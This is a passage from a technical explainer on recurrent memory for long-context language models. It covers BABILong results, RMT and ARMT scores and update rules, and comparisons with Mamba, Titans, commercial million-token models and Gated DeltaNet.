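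Both experiments used a curriculum, but the Lean result suggests that a curriculum is not enough by itself. The longer inputs also have to be ones where remembering information from far back improves the model's predictions.

### BABILong, a harder test of the same kind

According to the revised paper, no established benchmark covered such lengths. *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack* introduced the group's own benchmark, BABILong, in February 2024. In June, a fuller study, *BABILong* (Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2024), tested more than 30 language models.

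BABILong takes the sentences of a bAbI task and scatters them, in their original order, among the sentences of a book. Unlike the April tasks, it includes facts that are irrelevant to the question. A one-fact question comes with two to ten facts about people moving around, and the answer depends on the latest fact about the person in the question. A two-fact question might be "Where is the milk?", after Mary has picked up the milk and then walked to the hallway. Three-fact questions can come with up to 320 facts.

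This answers part of the earlier criticism. A model can no longer succeed by storing the first fact it reads, and some questions require it to combine two facts. Books also resemble the bAbI sentences more than the old distractor text did, since they tell stories about people. But Kuratov and colleagues concede that separating the facts from the book "might be straightforward", because the facts are short and all alike. The number of facts also doesn't grow with the length of the text, so a ten-million-token input for a one-fact question still has at most ten sentences worth storing.

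GPT-4 Turbo, with its window of 128,000 tokens, answered nearly all the one-fact questions when the facts came without any surrounding book text. With the window full, it answered six of 25 (24%). Each score comes from only 25 questions, but the decline was too large to be chance. Across the later and larger set of models, most handled one-fact questions well only up to about 4,000 tokens. The best, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a large Qwen 2.5 model, did so up to 64,000. Kuratov and colleagues set the threshold for good performance at 85%, and no general-purpose model reached it on two-fact questions when the facts were hidden in a book. These scores describe models available in 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

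Retrieval did little better. The system fetched the sentences most similar to the question and passed them to GPT-4, which answered about half of the one-fact questions correctly at lengths up to a million tokens and 16% at ten million. Similarity is a poor guide here because it ignores the order of events. The sentence "Mary went to the garden" matches a question about Mary equally well whether she went there first or last. In the milk example, the search may find the sentence where Mary picks up the milk but miss the one where she walks to the hallway, since that one doesn't mention milk. The researchers used a standard retrieval system without tuning it, and a system that kept track of order would probably have done better.

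The group's own entry was GPT-2 with 16 memory tokens. They fine-tuned it separately for each task on 10,000 examples, with inputs of up to 32 segments, or about 16,000 tokens, and then tested it on inputs of up to 11.1 million tokens. Rodkin, Kuratov and colleagues (2024) list the scores by task in *Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | GPT-4, 128,000 tokens | RMT, 128,000 tokens | RMT, 1 million | RMT, 10 million |
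|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 24 | 99.1 | 94.2 | 76.4 |
| Two facts | 8 | 56.3 | 25.5 | 16.2 |
| Three facts | 4 | 42.9 | 24.8 | 21.0 |
| Directions between places | 36 | 40.0 | 27.3 | 17.2 |
| Who gave what to whom | 48 | 78.1 | 48.0 | 27.3 |

The one-fact scores are impressive. The model answered 94% of questions correctly at about 60 times its longest training length, even though it had to replace old locations with new ones. It also processed input quickly for a model that takes segments in order, averaging about 19 seconds per million-token input on one A100. The comparison with GPT-4 is less informative because GPT-4 had only a few examples in its prompt.

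The memory failed on the harder tasks well before ten million tokens. On two-fact questions, the model was no better than guessing at ten million tokens and not much better at one million. The record of 11 million tokens therefore applies only to one-fact questions.

The row on directions between places is the hardest to reconcile with the 2023 result, because it uses the same type of bAbI question as the old *reasoning* task. BERT's accuracy on that task seemed to stay at roughly 80% or higher up to two million tokens. GPT-2 got 27% at one million, although it had more memory tokens and had trained on inputs more than four times as long. The two set-ups differ in several other ways. GPT-2 attends only to earlier tokens, it writes out its answer instead of choosing from a list, and its distractor text came from books. The scores don't show which difference mattered, only that the 2023 result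 depended on the set-up.

The group also tried a version that keeps the memory tokens from every earlier segment, about 20,000 sets at ten million tokens, and uses attention to retrieve information from them. This raised the one-fact score at that length from 76.4% to 86.0% but didn't help with two or three facts. Retrieval should have recovered any facts that were stored properly and later lost, so the problem probably lay partly in what the model wrote to memory.

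### A memory that stores pairs

Rodkin and colleagues, including all three people who wrote the April report, redesigned the memory. Their Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer (ARMT) still reads segment by segment and uses memory tokens, but after each segment, every layer turns its memory tokens into key-value pairs and stores them in a fixed-size matrix. Tokens in the next segment can then look up a key's value.

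To store a new pair, a layer first looks up the value already stored under that key, and then writes only the difference:

$$\bar{v} = \frac{A\,\phi(k)}{z^{T}\phi(k)}, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = A + \beta\,(v-\bar{v})\otimes\phi(k)$$

A is the matrix, k is the key and v is the new value. The function φ transforms keys so that different ones interfere less. The learned number β, between zero and one, sets how strongly to write. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other to make a table. The vector z is a running sum of the keys and keeps the recalled values at the right scale.

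Suppose the key represents Daniel and the stored value represents the hallway. When Daniel goes to the kitchen, the layer retrieves the hallway value, subtracts it and adds the kitchen value, leaving pairs about other people roughly unchanged. Plain RMT has no such rule, so it has to learn to rewrite its few vectors without damaging the rest of their content.

An older version of this scheme had a flaw that shows up only after many updates. It erased the old value from A but added the key to z again each time. After two writes under the same key, z contains that key twice, so the recalled value comes out at half strength and the next update fails to erase it completely. ARMT adds only the part of a key that z doesn't already contain:

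$$z_{\text{new}} = z + \gamma\,\phi(k), \qquad \gamma = 1-\frac{z^{T}\phi(k)}{\lVert\phi(k)\rVert^{2}}$$

For a new key that doesn't overlap with the others, γ is one. For a key already in z, it is zero.

Rodkin and colleagues tested the change on tiny models that read a list of key-value pairs, one pair per segment, and then had to give the value for one key. ARMT remembered more pairs than RMT, and more than Mamba, a recurrent model from 2023, when Mamba's memory was the same size as ARMT's. A version of RMT with separate memory tokens for every layer, but no matrix, did no better than the original, so the gain came from storing pairs in the matrix. In a second test, keys repeated and only the latest value counted. ARMT, trained on 50 updates, stayed accurate through 500.

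This test comes much closer to measuring how much a memory can hold than the April tasks did, and plain RMT did worst on it. That weakness probably also explains much of RMT's trouble on BABILong. At one million tokens, again with GPT-2 as the base model, ARMT correctly answered 99.4% of two-fact questions, compared with 25.5% for RMT, and 99.8% of questions about directions. Three-fact questions remained hard, and ARMT's accuracy on them was 72.1% at one million tokens and 37.0% at ten million.

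ARMT's best-known result is 79.9% on one-fact questions at 50 million tokens, about 3,000 times its longest training input. That score came from the best trained model. The average over three runs was 49.6%, with a standard deviation of 40 points, which implies that one run failed almost completely. The best plain RMT model reached 64.8% at the same length, so the new memory raised the best score on this task, the easiest one, by only about 15 points.

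ARMT predicted ordinary text, in this case Wikipedia articles, about as well as RMT did, despite its larger memory. Rodkin and colleagues observed that it tended to keep only the last segment in memory, and attributed this to the training rather than the design. Something similar had happened with the Lean proofs. Predicting the next word mostly rewards a model for using the words just before it, however large the model's memory is.

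### Comparisons with other memories

Rodkin and colleagues also fine-tuned a Mamba model of about the same size for BABILong. At 128,000 tokens, it correctly answered 86.7% of two-fact questions and 97.6% of questions about directions, compared with 56.3% and 40.0% for RMT. Mamba updates its state after every token instead of after every segment. It was too slow to test on longer inputs with the available software, so the results at the longest lengths cover only RMT and ARMT.

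A comparison from outside the group also put RMT behind a newer design. *Large Memory Models* presents LM2, a transformer that reads from and writes to a separate store through attention. According to a summary page for the paper, LM2 on average outperformed a recurrent memory transformer by 37% and a baseline Llama model by 86% on BABILong. The two figures imply that the recurrent memory transformer still did better than the baseline.

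Google's Titans departs further from the original idea. Its memory is a small neural network whose weights keep changing while the model reads, so storing a passage is a kind of training. *Titan-Llama* (2026) adds this type of memory to an existing Llama model, much as RMT added memory tokens to BERT. Up to 16,000 tokens, the length used in training, the modified model recovered most of the original's ability to find single facts. It did better than full attention on questions that involved choosing among several keys, but worse whenever it had to return several values, and its performance declined at 32,000 tokens. RMT kept working much further beyond its training length, but only on the exact type of question it had trained on.

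### How commercial models reached a million tokens

While the group was publishing these results, commercial models reached similar context lengths. Google introduced Gemini 1.5 with a million-token window in February 2024, the same month as the first BABILong paper, and by 2026 windows of that size were generally available.

The companies have published little about how they achieved such long context windows. Google describes Gemini 1.5 Pro as a transformer with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network, but this doesn't explain the long window. *TimeStampEval* (2025) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both credit changes to architecture and training aimed at finding single facts in long texts. Meta has been more open about Llama 3.1. As Kuratov and colleagues recount, Meta lengthened its training inputs in six stages, from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens,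 and moved to the next stage only when the model kept its scores on short texts and could find a planted fact at the current length. That resembles the RMT curriculum, but Llama 3.1 has no recurrent memory. There is no public evidence that any of the big commercial models uses RMT.

OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-4.1 and its two smaller versions could find a planted fact anywhere in a million tokens 100% of the time. This test is easier than BABILong because the model doesn't have to combine facts or track changes.

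*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) achieves such recall by storing the keys and values of all one million tokens outside the graphics card and fetching a few thousand tokens' worth for each request. Two openly available models, of seven and eight billion parameters, retrieved every planted fact this way. The store is about 130 GiB, or more than 130 kilobytes per token, whereas the entire memory of the 2023 BERT model was about 31 kilobytes at 32 bits per number. The newer models are much larger than BERT, but the difference gives an idea of how severely RMT compresses its input.

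### What a fixed-size memory loses

Recurrence has nevertheless returned to mainstream language models in another form. A Gated DeltaNet layer has a fixed-size state that it updates with each token, using learned gates to control what the state keeps. Raschka describes a common compromise that uses one full-attention layer for every three Gated DeltaNet layers, so the model can still compare distant tokens directly.

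Such layers lose a great deal of information without full attention over the whole text. *DeltaTTT* (2026) tested a Gated DeltaNet model with about 560 million parameters, whose attention reached back only 512 tokens, on inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The model was nearly perfect at every length on the easiest task, but its score on a second task fell from 76% at 4,000 tokens to 5% at 32,000. Both tasks require the model to retrieve one number, which is hidden in repeated filler text in the easy task and in essays in the other (*Voltic*, 2026). On a third task, which required recalling a random 36-character string hidden among essays, the score fell from 17.6% to 1.4%.

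These results quantify the 2023 objection about distractor text. The first two tasks require the model to remember the same amount, and only the surrounding text differs. The model can ignore uniform text and keep its state intact, but essays contain many details that might matter, and what the model stores from them competes with the number it has to remember.

Several groups have responded by storing more. Cui (2026), in *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention*, adds a small exact memory to Gated DeltaNet and reports much more reliable recall up to 32,000 tokens, 16 times the training length. *Memory Caching* lets the memory grow with the text, as the group's look-back version of RMT did in 2024, and narrows but does not close the gap with transformers on recall. *Dynamic Compression in Recurrent Networks* (2026) keeps the original tokens so that the model can reread selected passages and revise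 its state. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Reading*, instead attribute the problem to the reading procedure. They argue that recurrent models do badly because they have to process the whole text at once, which is a poor fit for a small memory.

Like Gated DeltaNet, RMT has to fill a fixed-size memory before the question arrives. ARMT is even more similar to Gated DeltaNet, because both update their memory with versions of the same rule, which replaces the old value stored under a key with a new one.

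The Gated DeltaNet scores are still not a test of RMT. Gated DeltaNet updates its state at every token, so it makes 32,000 updates over 32,000 tokens. An RMT with 512-position segments makes about 65, and can compare all the tokens in a segment before it updates its memory. The difference in training matters at least as much. Each RMT model that succeeded at a million tokens was trained on one type of question, so it could learn to discard everything else. A model that has to be ready for many types of question can't discard nearly as much, and no single RMT in the group's BABILong experiments had to handle many types.
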